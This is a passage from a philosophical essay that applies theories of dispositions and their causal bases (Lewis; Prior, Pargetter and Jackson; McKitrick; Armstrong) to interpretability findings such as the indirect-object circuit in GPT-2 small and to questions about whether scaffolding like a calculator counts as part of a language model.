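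A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together roughly carry out this procedure and sorted them into seven classes.

| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads (9) | detect at the second "Tom" that the name has occurred before, and where |
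| S-inhibition heads (4) | use this information to steer the name movers away from "Tom" |
| Name movers (3) | attend to the remaining name, "Anna", and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers (2) | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers (8) | take over if the name movers fail |

The duplicate-token heads attend directly from the second "Tom" to the first. The induction heads reach the same result through the word after the first "Tom", where the previous-token heads have recorded the name. The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, Tom) act at the last word of the prompt, where they pass on the position of the first "Tom" and so make the name movers attend to it less. The researchers also checked that the name movers copy names in general. When they simulated a name mover attending only to a given name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens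 over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

To find these heads, the researchers worked backwards from the logits. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's contribution to a later component with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the right name's lead shrank, the head mattered to that component. They also computed the averages for their ablations from sentences of this kind, because an average over ordinary task sentences would have kept the helpful information that one of the names occurs twice.

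The circuit contains 18% of the model's 144 heads but just 1.1% of all head-position pairs, because it includes each head only at the position in the sentence where that head performs its function.

The researchers tested sufficiency by ablating all heads outside the circuit. The right name's average lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. By Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's definition, the circuit falls slightly short of being the basis of a probabilistic disposition, because the ablation changes the chance. At a temperature of 1, a lead of 3.56 makes "Anna" about 35 times as likely as "Tom", and a lead of 3.10 makes it about 22 times as likely. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's lead, so the test cannot establish that the 26 heads are *the* basis.

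Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit left anything out. If it contains every head that the model uses for the task, then the circuit on its own and the whole model should perform about equally well when the same circuit heads are ablated from both. In symbols, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for any set K of heads in the circuit, where F is the average lead, C the circuit and M the model. The difference was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when the researchers searched for sets that made it large, they found some for which it reached 3.09, almost as much as the model's entire lead. So the model's performance depends on something outside the circuit.

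Necessity was harder to show. Ablating all three name movers lowered the lead by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers therefore tested whether removing each head made a difference once they had also removed some suitable set of other heads. It always did, but for some heads the difference was as small as 1% of the original lead. This shows that every head in the circuit can affect the lead, but not that each one is necessary.

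The circuit's procedure also suggests how to make the model fail. If a sentence in the middle mentions Anna again ("Anna had a good day"), both names occur twice, although Anna still gets the keys. With such additions, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned Tom instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit. Even so, the errors suggest that the 26 heads ground a disposition to pick the name that occurs once, which is usually but not always the indirect object.

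In all these tests, the researchers left the feedforward blocks intact. In a separate experiment, the model could still do the task when they ablated any single block except the first, but it could not do the task at all when they ablated every block after the first. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only together with feedforward blocks, which the circuit does not include.

### Parts that every task needs

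Michael Li and Nishant Subramani studied such shared parts in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They extracted circuits for six tasks from five models with two to four billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours mentioned in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every part of the model affected the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the parts they kept for at least half of its examples.

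They did this once with heads and whole feedforward blocks as the parts, and once with neurons, the individual units inside a feedforward block. They then measured the circuits' consistency and specificity. Consistency is the share of the parts kept for a single example that also belong to the task's circuit. Specificity is how much more performance on a task drops when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's circuit is. If ablating the addition circuit lowered a model's accuracy at addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating the other tasks' circuits lowered it by 50 points on average, the specificity would be 10 points. The table gives the results for two methods of estimating the effects, EAP-IG and RelP.

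| | Heads and feedforward blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, EAP-IG (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency, RelP (median) | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The circuits made of heads and blocks varied little across examples, but they also varied little across tasks. Ablating a different task's circuit did nearly as much harm as ablating the task's own. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, except in indirect object identification, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. However, few of the same neurons recurred across examples. Circuits also depended heavily on the method used to find them. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined parts, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for a single task shared only 23%.

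In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 feedforward blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whatever was relevant to the task. Li and Subramani suggest that the shared blocks do general work that every task depends on, such as storing knowledge and converting tokens into a useful form.

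Lewis's analysis includes such parts in the basis of each capability rather than treating them as background conditions, since it rules out incomplete bases and the shared blocks are intrinsic to the network. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's definition gives the same result if the stimulus is just the prompt, since the prompt and the heads are not sufficient for the manifestation without the blocks. *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (McKitrick 1999) counts background conditions among the circumstances in which a disposition manifests itself, but its examples are things like air temperature and gravity. These differ from the feedforward blocks because a glass keeps its structure when the temperature changes, while a network that lost its blocks would be a different network.

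The bases of different capabilities would then overlap, but this is not an objection. McKitrick notes that a metal's dispositions to conduct heat and to conduct electricity have the same basis. A network could likewise use the same blocks to add numbers and to pick out names, with the prompt determining which it does.

A part that every task needs cannot explain why a model can do one task and not another. A missing feedforward block may explain why a damaged copy of GPT-2 small cannot pick out "Anna" when the intact model can, but if arithmetic uses the same block, it does not do much to explain why the model is good at this task and bad at arithmetic. It is sensible to count the shared parts as belonging to the full basis, and to treat a circuit as a proposal about which part of that basis distinguishes one capability from the model's others. Most of Li and Subramani's circuits of heads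 and blocks fail by this standard, with addition as the exception. When they ablated only the components that the addition circuit did not share with another task's circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy at addition and 25% on the other tasks.

*The Identity Theory* avoids the question with a looser definition, in which a basis is any categorical property that contributes causally to a disposition's manifestation. Each of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small might then qualify by itself, as would every feedforward block that helps. This definition fits how researchers talk when they say that a head is "responsible" for something, but it is too loose, because discovering a whole circuit would then add nothing.

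The basis of a capability may stay the same from prompt to prompt even though the neuron circuits are inconsistent. All the neurons and their weights are in the network, whether or not a given prompt makes much use of them. A blow to the rim of a glass breaks different bonds from a blow to its foot, but the glass has both sets of bonds beforehand, and its fragility depends on both. Similarly, the basis of a capability could include every neuron that matters for at least one example of the task. But this set might be very large. Each example's circuit has tens of thousands of neurons, and if hardly any recur, a thousand examples could include much of the network, which would make the basis almost as uninformative as the full set of weights.

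### Intrinsic and extrinsic dispositions

So far the candidates for the basis have all been inside the network, as required by Lewis's principle that intrinsic duplicates are disposed alike. Lewis accepts that this principle could have surprising consequences. If physicists discovered that negative charge depends on the state of some surrounding medium, charge would be an extrinsic property, and electrons would not be disposed to repel one another. Lewis would rather accept that risk than call Willie dangerous because of his brother. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's definition does not require the basis to be intrinsic.

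Sydney Shoemaker's example of a key challenges Lewis's principle. The key can open locks of a certain design, and it can also open Shoemaker's front door. If someone fits a different lock to the door, the key can no longer open it, although the key itself hasn't changed. One reply is that the key only ever had the disposition to open locks of that design, and that "can open my front door" is an indirect way of referring to that disposition. McKitrick answers that the key has both dispositions. If a locksmith alters the lock and the key together so that they still fit, the key loses its disposition to open locks of the old design but can still open the door, which is what its owner cares about.

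McKitrick argues that many other dispositions are extrinsic. A city may be safe from air attack only because a foreign country runs a defence system outside the city. If that country withdraws the system, the city becomes vulnerable without any change inside it. Vulnerability looks like a disposition by the usual criteria, since it has a manifestation (harm) and a stimulus (an attack), and something vulnerable would typically suffer harm if attacked. An opponent could say that the city was vulnerable all along and that the defence system masked this, as packing masks the fragility of a glass. McKitrick agrees that people sometimes use "vulnerable" in this way, but she finds it more natural to say that the defences make the city less vulnerable, as bodyguards do for a person walking through a park at night.

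*Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (Park 2017) defends the traditional view, partly by appealing to the intuition that an object would have its dispositions even in a world that contained nothing else. This is plausible for fragility but much less plausible for the power to open Shoemaker's front door, which could hardly exist in a world without the door. The intuition therefore gives little support to anyone who doesn't already think that all dispositions are like fragility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with McKitrick, who allows that the disagreement may be partly verbal, because a philosopher could reserve the word "disposition" for intrinsic properties.

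For language models, which of two properties a claim concerns matters more than who is right about the word. Suppose a model cannot multiply seven-digit numbers itself, but can call a calculator program and copy the result into its answer. A company runs two copies and connects only one to the calculator. Both copies are disposed to give the right product *when asked with a calculator connected*. McKitrick makes the same point about a wooden block that is sturdy on Earth but shatters when an astronaut drops it on Neptune. Even on Earth, the block was disposed to shatter if dropped in Neptune's conditions, so it did not acquire that disposition on arrival. But only the connected copy is disposed to give the right product in its actual set-up. It would lose this disposition if someone disconnected the calculator, much as the key loses its power over the front door.

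The basis of the connected copy's success is partly outside the network. Lewis observes that when two things produce an effect together, one can also attribute a disposition to the system they form. The system of model and calculator is disposed to give correct products, and this disposition is intrinsic to the system. The disposition's basis includes the weights the model uses to write the command and copy the result, and the calculator's code, which does the multiplying.

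A researcher who looked only inside the network could easily miss that the calculator does the multiplying. If she ablated the heads that write the command to the calculator, the model would get its products wrong. If she instead ablated every head except these and the copying heads, it might still get them right. The heads would then pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency, and she might wrongly report them as a multiplication circuit. She could discover the mistake by making the calculator always return a number one too high, because the model's answers would then be one too high as well.

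### What counts as the model

Whether the calculator is part of the model depends on how the model is defined. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model by its architecture and parameters, whatever hardware it runs on. Everything else in the system is scaffolding, including the tokenizer, which splits the text into tokens, and the procedure for choosing a token from the logits. Developers may also add scaffolding such as hidden instructions, content filters and tools like calculators.

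Harding and Sharadin propose a "fixed point" rule for deciding which of these things belong to the model. To the extent that testers keep a feature of the scaffolding the same in all their evaluations, it makes sense to count it as part of the model. If they vary it, it is a background condition. Harding and Sharadin count the tokenizer as a background condition. Developers train a network with one particular tokenizer, but researchers sometimes try others. In one study that Harding and Sharadin cite, a different way of splitting the input into tokens significantly improved language models' scores on the Abstract Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids.

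Under this rule, testers' habits help determine which object people mean by "the model", but they do not change the properties of the weights. People can then ask which dispositions that object has. If everyone always used the standard tokenizer, it would count as part of the model, and a model that could solve the puzzles only with a different tokenizer would lack the ability. Once testers started to vary the tokenizer, the same file of weights would count as having had the ability all along. Harding and Sharadin regard the choice of object as largely a matter of convention, to be judged by its usefulness for evaluation.

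However, convention alone cannot settle what is part of the model and what is a background condition. If testers connect the calculator in some tests but not in others, the fixed-point rule makes it a background condition. Harding and Sharadin's account requires reliable success under only one set of background conditions, so it would imply that the bare network can multiply seven-digit numbers. They do say that especially complex scaffolding creates a new model, but a calculator is not complex.

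A better reason to exclude the calculator is that it supplies the answer. A tokenizer contains no products, and it treats the digits in a multiplication problem just as it treats the same digits in a telephone number. A model needs it, like the shared feedforward blocks, for every task involving text. The 57-parameter adder needs similar help because it works on numbers written backwards. A program that reverses the digits of numbers written the usual way lets the network add them, but leaves all the adding to the network.

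Even so, the tokenizer affects what researchers can conclude from a circuit. Wang and colleagues used only names that GPT-2's tokenizer keeps as single tokens. If a different tokenizer split "Anna" into "An" and "na", the model would have to produce the name in two steps. The 26 heads would still have the same weights, but the experiments do not establish whether they could produce a name this way.

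## Whether a circuit is a categorical property

Defenders of the identity theory usually have categorical bases in mind, as when they equate fragility with a molecular structure, which nobody defines by what a glass would do. Researchers, however, usually describe the parts of a circuit by what they do. Wang and colleagues, for example, sorted 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small into classes with names like "name mover" and "S-inhibition head". A circuit described this way looks like a set of smaller dispositions, and it is not obvious that those dispositions have a categorical basis.

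### The labels in a circuit diagram

"Name mover" clearly fails the semantic criterion for a categorical property, because its definition mentions what a head would do, which is attend to a name and raise that name's logit. "Backup name mover" also specifies a stimulus, the failure of the ordinary name movers, and a manifestation, copying the name in their place. These heads normally do little of this copying, so their disposition is mostly unmanifested, like the fragility of the glass that stays in its cupboard.

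The arrows in a circuit diagram are dispositional too. An arrow from an S-inhibition head to a name mover means that changing the first head's output would change what the second attends to. Researchers also give each head an address, such as 9.9 for one of the name movers, which is the tenth head in the tenth layer because numbering starts at zero. The address identifies the head without reference to names or copying, but it doesn't help explain either one, because every network with the same design has a head 9.9.

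Explaining a disposition by other dispositions can be empty. If researchers labelled a head the "indirect-object head" and said it lets the model pick out indirect objects, this would explain no more than saying that a medicine makes people drowsy because it is soporific. The labels in the GPT-2 circuit are more informative. A name mover would copy "Tom" as readily as "Anna" if it attended to "Tom", and the S-inhibition heads matter mainly because they affect where the name movers attend. Neither kind of head can pick out an indirect object alone, so the circuit explains that ability in terms of different, simpler ones.

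A circuit can also be a causal basis without being categorical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the definitions of a causal basis by Lewis and by Prior, Pargetter and Jackson both allow one disposition to be the basis of another.

### From weights to electrons

A more detailed description of a head would list its weights. Each head in GPT-2 small has four matrices, or tables of numbers. Two of them, the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K, determine where the head attends. The residual stream holds 768 numbers for each token, and each of these matrices turns them into 64. If x is the list for the current token and y the list for an earlier one, the head gives the earlier token the score

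(xW_Q) · (yW_K) / 8,

leaving out some constants that GPT-2 adds. The dot means that the head multiplies the two lists of 64 numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The higher the score, the more the head attends to that token. The other two matrices determine what information the head brings back from there.

The matrices contain more detail than the label. Doubling every number in W_Q and halving every number in W_K would leave all the attention scores unchanged, so the head would have the same disposition to attend to names. The weights therefore look like a structure that underlies the disposition, much as molecular structure underlies fragility.

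Whether the weights are categorical depends on what it means for a network to have them. Suppose the number in row 5, column 12 of W_Q is 0.3. Nothing in the definition of 0.3 mentions behaviour, but a printout of the matrix contains the same number and can't complete a sentence. A working network uses 0.3 as a multiplier, so if the fifth number in the token's list were 2, this weight would add 0.6 to the twelfth number of the result. The weight is therefore categorical when considered as a mere number, but a mere number does nothing, and the multiplier that helps produce the answer is dispositional.

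One could try to avoid this dilemma by saying that the computer running the network physically stores the number 0.3. Computers that run language models typically keep the weights in memory chips, where a capacitor stores each binary digit by being charged or empty. To read the digit, the chip connects the capacitor to a wire and detects whether the wire's voltage rises or falls slightly. In some chips, a charged capacitor stands for 1 in some places and 0 in others, depending on how the surrounding circuitry reads it. So "stores a 1" is also a dispositional description, because it refers to what the chip would output if the digit were read.

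At the physical level below this, a charged capacitor differs from an empty one by tens of thousands of electrons on one of its plates. The number and location of these electrons are good candidates for categorical properties, since they are defined, like shape, without reference to behaviour. But this description is far removed from the circuit. At 16 bits per weight, the four matrices of one head take up about 3.1 million capacitors, and those of all 26 heads about 82 million. The computer may also use different capacitors each time it loads the model. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model is its architecture and parameters, whatever hardware it runs on. If so, these charges are properties of the computer and not of the model, and anyone who insists that the basis of a capability be categorical will have to look for it in the computer.

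Even there, only the arrangement of the electrons is clearly categorical. Crane (1995) points out in *Introduction* that physics often defines its properties by their effects. Crane cites, for example, a dictionary of physics that defines electric charge as the property of some particles that gives rise to an interaction between them. Crane also quotes Simon Blackburn's conclusion that physics never discovers a cause that isn't dispositional.

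### Bare dispositions

If charge has no further basis, it is a bare disposition, meaning it has no causal basis distinct from itself. A model's capabilities are not bare, because the weights and the charges in the computer underlie them. But if charge is bare, even a complete physical description of the computer would have to mention dispositions. In *Four Theories of Pure Dispositions*, Bauer names five metaphysicians, including Jennifer McKitrick and Stephen Mumford, who accept that bare dispositions are at least possible.

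*Three theses about dispositions* rules out bare dispositions by claiming that every disposition has a causal basis and that no disposition is identical to its basis. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson support the first claim with an argument from determinism. If the laws of nature and the earlier state of the world settle that a fragile object would break, they argue, something must be causally sufficient for the breaking.

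McKitrick considers this argument in *The bare metaphysical possibility of bare dispositions* and finds no reason to deny that bare dispositions are possible. One problem is that determinism implies only that the same past and the same laws always lead to the same future, not that every event has a cause. The laws of some world might guarantee that a bell rings every noon even though nothing causes it to ring. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson could reply by simply assuming that every event has a cause.

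Even with that assumption, they would not know where the cause is. The condition sufficient for the breaking might lie partly outside the object, as it does when Willie's brother attacks someone. If it lies within the object, it might be the disposition itself. Suppose an electron's charge causes it to repel another electron that comes near. The charge and the stimulus are then together causally sufficient for the repulsion, so the charge meets Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's definition of a basis. Their first claim would be true of charge, even though charge would still be a bare disposition.

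They need their second claim to exclude this possibility. They defend it mainly with cases like glass and salt, which are fragile because of different structures. It is unclear how such cases could show that charge is distinct from its basis, since charge may have no basis other than itself.

Michael Smith and Daniel Stoljar object to bare dispositions for another reason. On the standard theory of conditionals, the truth of "this electron would repel another if one came near" depends on the possible situations most similar to the actual one. In one possible situation, another electron comes near and the first repels it. In a second, the first attracts it. If charge is bare, nothing non-dispositional about the actual world makes the repelling situation more similar to it than the attracting one. The two situations would then differ in a "bare similarity" to the actual world, which Smith and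 Stoljar find unacceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, McKitrick replies that bare dispositions do not imply bare similarities, and that anyone who already accepts bare dispositions has little reason to reject bare similarities. The second reply is stronger, because insisting that similarity must rest on non-dispositional facts is close to assuming that dispositions must rest on them.

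### The argument from structureless particles

The best argument that bare dispositions exist comes from physics. Experiments have found no parts inside electrons or quarks, so if an electron's charge, mass and spin are all dispositions, it is hard to see what their basis could be. The philosopher William Alston wrote of such particles that "their dispositions will be ultimate properties".

Hoffman, in *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*, answers that Alston confuses two explanations. One uses the structure of salt to show the mechanism by which it dissolves. The other explains why a particular crystal is soluble by citing only that it is salt and that, by a law of nature, salt dissolves in water. An object without parts has no such mechanism, but it can still belong to a kind that a law covers. For example, it might be disposed to behave in a certain way because it is a photon.

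This saves the claim that every disposition has a basis, but only by making it much weaker. If physicists define electrons by their charge, mass and spin, then saying that something repels other electrons because it is an electron comes close to saying that a medicine causes sleep because it is soporific. Hoffman's basis is also not categorical by the semantic criterion, unless "electron" can be defined without mentioning what electrons do.

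The metaphysician Neil Williams has a better reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Williams accepts that fundamental particles have no parts but denies that their dispositions must be bare. A particle could have categorical properties as a whole, and its dispositions could depend on those. Physicists would describe the particle in dispositional terms either way, because all they can do is "poke and prod" particles and see how they react.

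People who can use a language model only through a website are in a similar position. They can send it prompts and read the answers, so everything they learn about it concerns what it would do. They would be wrong to conclude that the model has no weights. However, the model's developers can inspect the weights, while nobody has ever inspected an electron except by seeing what it does to other things. The comparison shows that dispositional evidence is compatible with a categorical basis, but it gives no reason to think that electrons have one.

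Williams thinks there are good metaphysical reasons to believe in categorical properties. Crane is more doubtful and finds a hidden nature that no one can describe in terms of its effects more mysterious than dispositions that have no further basis. Since both sides expect the same experimental results, physics is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

### Properties that are both dispositional and qualitative

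The search for a categorical basis assumes that a property is either dispositional or categorical. C. B. Martin, who devised the electro-fink, came to reject this assumption. According to Crane, Martin's early "Limit View" was that the purely dispositional and the purely categorical are two ends of a scale, and every actual property lies somewhere between them.

Martin and John Heil later defended the bolder view that a property's dispositional nature and its qualitative (that is, categorical) nature are identical with each other and with the property itself. *Pure Powers Are Not Powerful Qualities* contrasts this view with two rivals, one on which all fundamental properties are purely qualitative and one on which they are all purely dispositional. A ball's roundness, for example, is a way the ball is here and now, and it also makes the ball disposed to roll. Martin and Heil would say that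 this is one property, not a shape with a disposition added. Heil calls the usual distinction between dispositional and qualitative properties "deeply flawed", as quoted in *The Identity Theory of Powers Revised*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that the two natures seem to be different things, even if they are compatible, and that the view's defenders need to explain in more detail how they could be the same. Saying that they are identical does not explain how.

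If Martin and Heil are right, the physical state of a memory chip is both categorical and dispositional at every level. Their view would not change how the semantic criterion classifies descriptions, because that criterion concerns definitions. "Name mover" would still be defined by what a head does, and "so many electrons on this plate" by number and place alone. Two descriptions that differ in this way may refer to the same state.

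### Identity with a dispositional basis

The dispute between the identity theory and the higher-order view does not depend on finding a categorical level. Morphine makes people drowsy because its molecules bind to certain receptors in the brain. "Binds to receptors" is a dispositional description, but chemists had to discover that it was true of morphine. Friend and Kimpton-Nye allow that the property that realizes a disposition such as being soporific may itself be a power, meaning a property that is dispositional by nature. They still consider it important whether the two properties are identical.

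The same question arises about GPT-2 small, even if its circuit consists only of smaller dispositions. The model's disposition to rank "Anna" above "Tom" is defined by prompts and answers, while the circuit is defined by what 26 heads do to one another's inputs and to the logits. An identity theorist can hold that these are two descriptions of one property. On the higher-order view, the model's disposition is the property of having some arrangement that produces such answers from such prompts, and the 26 heads are only one arrangement that does so.

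Some identity theorists, such as the philosopher David Armstrong, also require the basis to be categorical. They would have to replace the description of the heads with a description of the charges in the memory chips, or of whatever underlies them. They would then face the same disagreement about whether the capability *is* that physical state or the property of having some such state.

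## The view that a disposition is identical to its basis

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong and J. L. Mackie both held that any disposition is the same property as its causal basis. Armstrong explained his version in *Dispositions: A Debate* (1996, edited by Crane), where he argues with C. B. Martin and U. T. Place. All three accept that if an unstruck glass would break when struck, something in the world must make this true. Place thinks the glass's microstructure causes a further property, brittleness. Armstrong thinks there is only the microstructure, and that the word "brittle" refers to it by its effect of making the glass shatter when struck.

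One of Armstrong's reasons is economy, since a theory with only categorical properties needs fewer kinds of thing. He also found irreducible dispositions strange, because the brittleness of a glass that never breaks would "point" to an event that never happens. Thoughts can be about things that don't exist, but Armstrong was reluctant to believe that a property of a glass could be.

Laws of nature then have to connect the microstructure with the shattering, so that a glass with this structure shatters if someone strikes it. Armstrong argues that such laws must be more than regularities in what actually happens. Even if everyone at a gathering is wearing a wristwatch, it doesn't follow that an absent person would have worn one if they had come. He therefore takes laws to be relations between properties, and he admits that he has to accept these strong laws to avoid positing dispositions in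 addition to their bases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Toby Handfield objects that Armstrong's laws involve events that never happen just as much as brittleness does. If Handfield is right, Armstrong has moved this strange feature from the glass to the laws without removing it.

Place argues against the identity theory that to say an engine's cylinders have a certain capacity is not to say that the engine has a certain horsepower. He adds that people investigate a thing's microstructure and its dispositions in different ways. Armstrong replies that two statements, or two "routes of access", can concern a single feature. This is a good reply, since astronomers once observed Venus in the morning and in the evening without realising that it was one planet. But the engine is an awkward example for Armstrong, because engines with the same cylinder capacity can differ in power, so the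 capacity is at most part of the basis of an engine's horsepower.

### The argument from causal roles

Armstrong first argued in this way about the mind. As Crane explains, Armstrong defined a mental state as a state of a person that is apt to bring about certain behaviour. He held that the state which does this is in fact a brain state, and concluded that mental states are brain states. Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, examines a general version of the argument that Stephen Mumford gave for all dispositions. Applied to a rubber band, it goes as follows:

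1. Elasticity plays a certain causal role, which is to make the band spring back after someone stretches it.
2. The band's polymer chains play this role.
3. Properties that play the same causal role are one property.
4. So the band's elasticity is the property of having those polymer chains.

The chains are long molecules linked together in a network. Pulling on the band straightens them. When the pull stops, their thermal motion tangles them up again and the band shortens.

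Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue in *Three theses about dispositions* that dispositions are not causally active, so they deny that elasticity plays a causal role. Mumford responds that it would be absurd to say that something dissolved in water because it was fragile. He concludes that fragility has its own causal role, which is to cause breaking. Paterson explains the absurdity differently. Anyone who understands "fragile" knows that it has to do with breaking, and this would be so even if being fragile were only a matter of its being possible for a blow to break the thing. Mumford's example therefore shows which manifestation belongs to fragility, but not that fragility causes it.

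The claim that the polymer chains play the role has much better support. Mumford points to a long history of scientists explaining manifestations by the mechanisms behind them, and Paterson accepts this step. But a full description of the mechanism has to include more than the chains. Raw rubber has few links between its chains, so they can slide past one another, and the rubber may not recover its shape. A rubber ball dipped in liquid nitrogen has both the chains and the links, but it shatters when dropped because the chains are too cold to move freely. So the basis of elasticity is having linked chains that are free to move.

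Prior, Pargetter and Jackson also argue that a disposition would be a different property from its basis even if it had only one basis, because some other structural property might "swamp" the basis, leaving an object with the basis but without the disposition. McKitrick replies that such an object may still have the disposition and merely be unable to show it, like a fragile glass with internal supports. If it has lost the disposition, then the property it still has was never sufficient for the manifestation, and so was not the basis. The frozen ball is an example of this second case. It is no longer elastic, and having linked chains was only part of what made it elastic.

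The principle that properties with the same causal role are one property comes from a theory that Armstrong rejects. Rupert quotes its leading defender, Sydney Shoemaker, who holds that a property's causal features are essential to it and that "properties having the same causal features are identical". Paterson calls this principle the standard account of property identity, but it is more controversial than that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Armstrong and most others who think that all properties are categorical believe that each property has an inner nature that is only contingently connected with its effects. On their view, two properties could have exactly the same effects and still be different.

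### Whether the two roles are the same

Even granting Shoemaker's principle, the argument works only if "causal role" means the same thing throughout. A property's total role includes everything it contributes to what its bearers do. Making things spring back is only part of the total role of the polymer chains. They also make a rubber band with a weight hanging from it shorten when warmed, whereas a steel spring in the same conditions gets slightly longer.

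Shoemaker's principle must concern total roles, because different properties can share part of a role. The crystal lattice of a steel spring makes the spring recover its shape, as polymer chains do for rubber, but the lattice and the chains are different properties. The argument for identity therefore needs the premise that elasticity does everything the chains do, including making a loaded band shorten when warmed, and nothing in the definition of elasticity supports that premise.

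An identity theorist can answer that the definition mentions only one of the things elasticity does. If a neighbour describes Maria as "the woman who fixed the boiler", it doesn't follow that fixing boilers is all she does. But this answer assumes that elasticity is the property of having the chains, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

Metals raise the same difficulty. In McKitrick's example, a metal conducts heat and electricity because of the same basis. If the identity theory is true, copper's disposition to conduct heat is the same property as its disposition to conduct electricity. But diamond conducts heat better than copper and hardly conducts electricity. An identity theorist can consistently say that "conducts heat" and "conducts electricity" refer to one property in copper and to different properties in diamond. But someone who wasn't already an identity theorist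 would more naturally say that copper has two dispositions with a single basis.

Armstrong's own argument avoids the trouble with total roles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises it, dispositions are by definition the properties that play certain roles, and their bases are what in fact play those roles, so dispositions are their bases. If "the band's elasticity" means "the property of the band that makes it spring back", and the polymer chains are what makes it spring back, the identity follows. Similarly, if Maria is the one who fixed the boiler, then the woman who fixed the boiler is Maria, whatever else she does.

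This argument is valid, but it depends on reading "elasticity" as a name for whatever plays the role. A defender of the higher-order view would say that "elasticity" means *having* some property that plays that role. In a 1973 book, Armstrong defended his reading by arguing that scientists and others often call brittleness a kind of molecular bonding, and that there seems to be no objection to this. Paterson answers that people also call the bonding the *reason* a glass is brittle, which suggests that the two are different. Ordinary talk supports both readings, so it doesn't establish the definition Armstrong needs.

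### Armstrong's contingent identity

Armstrong calls the identity between brittleness and a microstructure contingent, meaning that it is true but might have been false. He contrasts it with the identity between heat and the motion of molecules, since he agrees with the philosopher Saul Kripke that heat could not have been anything else. His model for brittleness is the identity between genes and sections of DNA. Genes are by definition whatever plays the main causal role in passing on hereditary characteristics. Sections of DNA play this role, but if the laws of nature had been different, something else might have. Likewise, a different microstructure might have made the glass shatter, and brittleness would then have been that microstructure.

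Armstrong also denies that a property's place in the network of laws is essential to it. Under different laws, the polymer chains in a rubber band might have stayed straight after someone pulled on them. The band would still have had the property that is in fact its elasticity, without being elastic.

Many philosophers consider contingent identity impossible. Paterson mentions Kripke's view that belief in contingent identity confuses what could have been otherwise with what people don't know in advance. It took research to discover that genes are sections of DNA, but nothing could have failed to be identical to itself. If the band's elasticity and its chains are a single property, it is hard to see how they could have been two.

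### The objection from rigid designators

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson turn this worry into an argument using Kripke's idea of a rigid designator, an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "Red" is rigid, but "the colour of British postboxes" is not, because it would have referred to green if the Post Office had chosen green paint. When two rigid designators refer to the same thing, the identity statement linking them is true in every possible situation in which that thing exists, since neither expression ever refers to anything else.

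For elasticity, their argument runs as follows:

1. "Elasticity" and "having linked polymer chains" are both rigid designators.
2. If elasticity is the property of having such chains, it is that property in every possible situation.
3. A disposition might have had a different basis, so there are possible situations in which something is elastic but has no such chains.
4. In those situations, elasticity is not the property of having such chains, because something has one and lacks the other.
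5. Elasticity is therefore not that property in any situation, including the actual one.

Some elastic things, such as steel springs, have no polymer chains, and a separate objection from multiple realization starts from this fact. The argument from rigid designators requires only that a different basis be *possible*, so it would apply even if everything that actually had a disposition had the same basis for it.

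An identity theorist might try to explain this possibility away, as Kripke does for heat. People seem able to imagine heat without moving molecules, but Kripke says they are really imagining something else causing the sensation that heat normally causes. That sensation is only a sign of heat and can occur without it. Kripke argues that the same explanation fails for pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain. Someone who imagines pain without a certain brain state is therefore imagining pain itself rather than a sign of it.

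Prior, Pargetter and Jackson hold that fragility resembles pain in this respect. They say that breaking when dropped is part of the definition of "fragile", not an outward sign of fragility, so anything that would break when dropped is fragile, whatever its structure. If they are right, an identity theorist cannot claim that breakable things with a different structure only seem fragile.

### Replies to the objection

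Bucknell (2015), in a doctoral thesis also called *Dispositions*, denies that breaking when dropped is part of the definition of fragility, citing finks, masks and mimics. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson themselves describe a toughened glass that an Evil Demon will destroy with lightning if anyone knocks it over. They agree that this glass is not fragile and explain that being struck by lightning is the wrong way to break. Bucknell concludes that breaking is only a sign that helps people identify fragile things, as a sensation helps them identify heat. If so, someone who imagines fragility without its usual basis may be imagining only the sign.

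This reply proves less than Bucknell needs. Imagine a material without polymer chains that always recovers its shape when stretched, because of its own structure rather than a demon's help. Almost everyone would call it elastic, but if Bucknell were right, it could merely seem elastic, as fool's gold merely seems to be gold. The counterexamples refute the simple conditional analysis, but not every definition based on what a thing would do. Lewis's reformed analysis, for instance, handles finks and still counts the material as elastic, because it requires only that some intrinsic property would cause the material to spring back.

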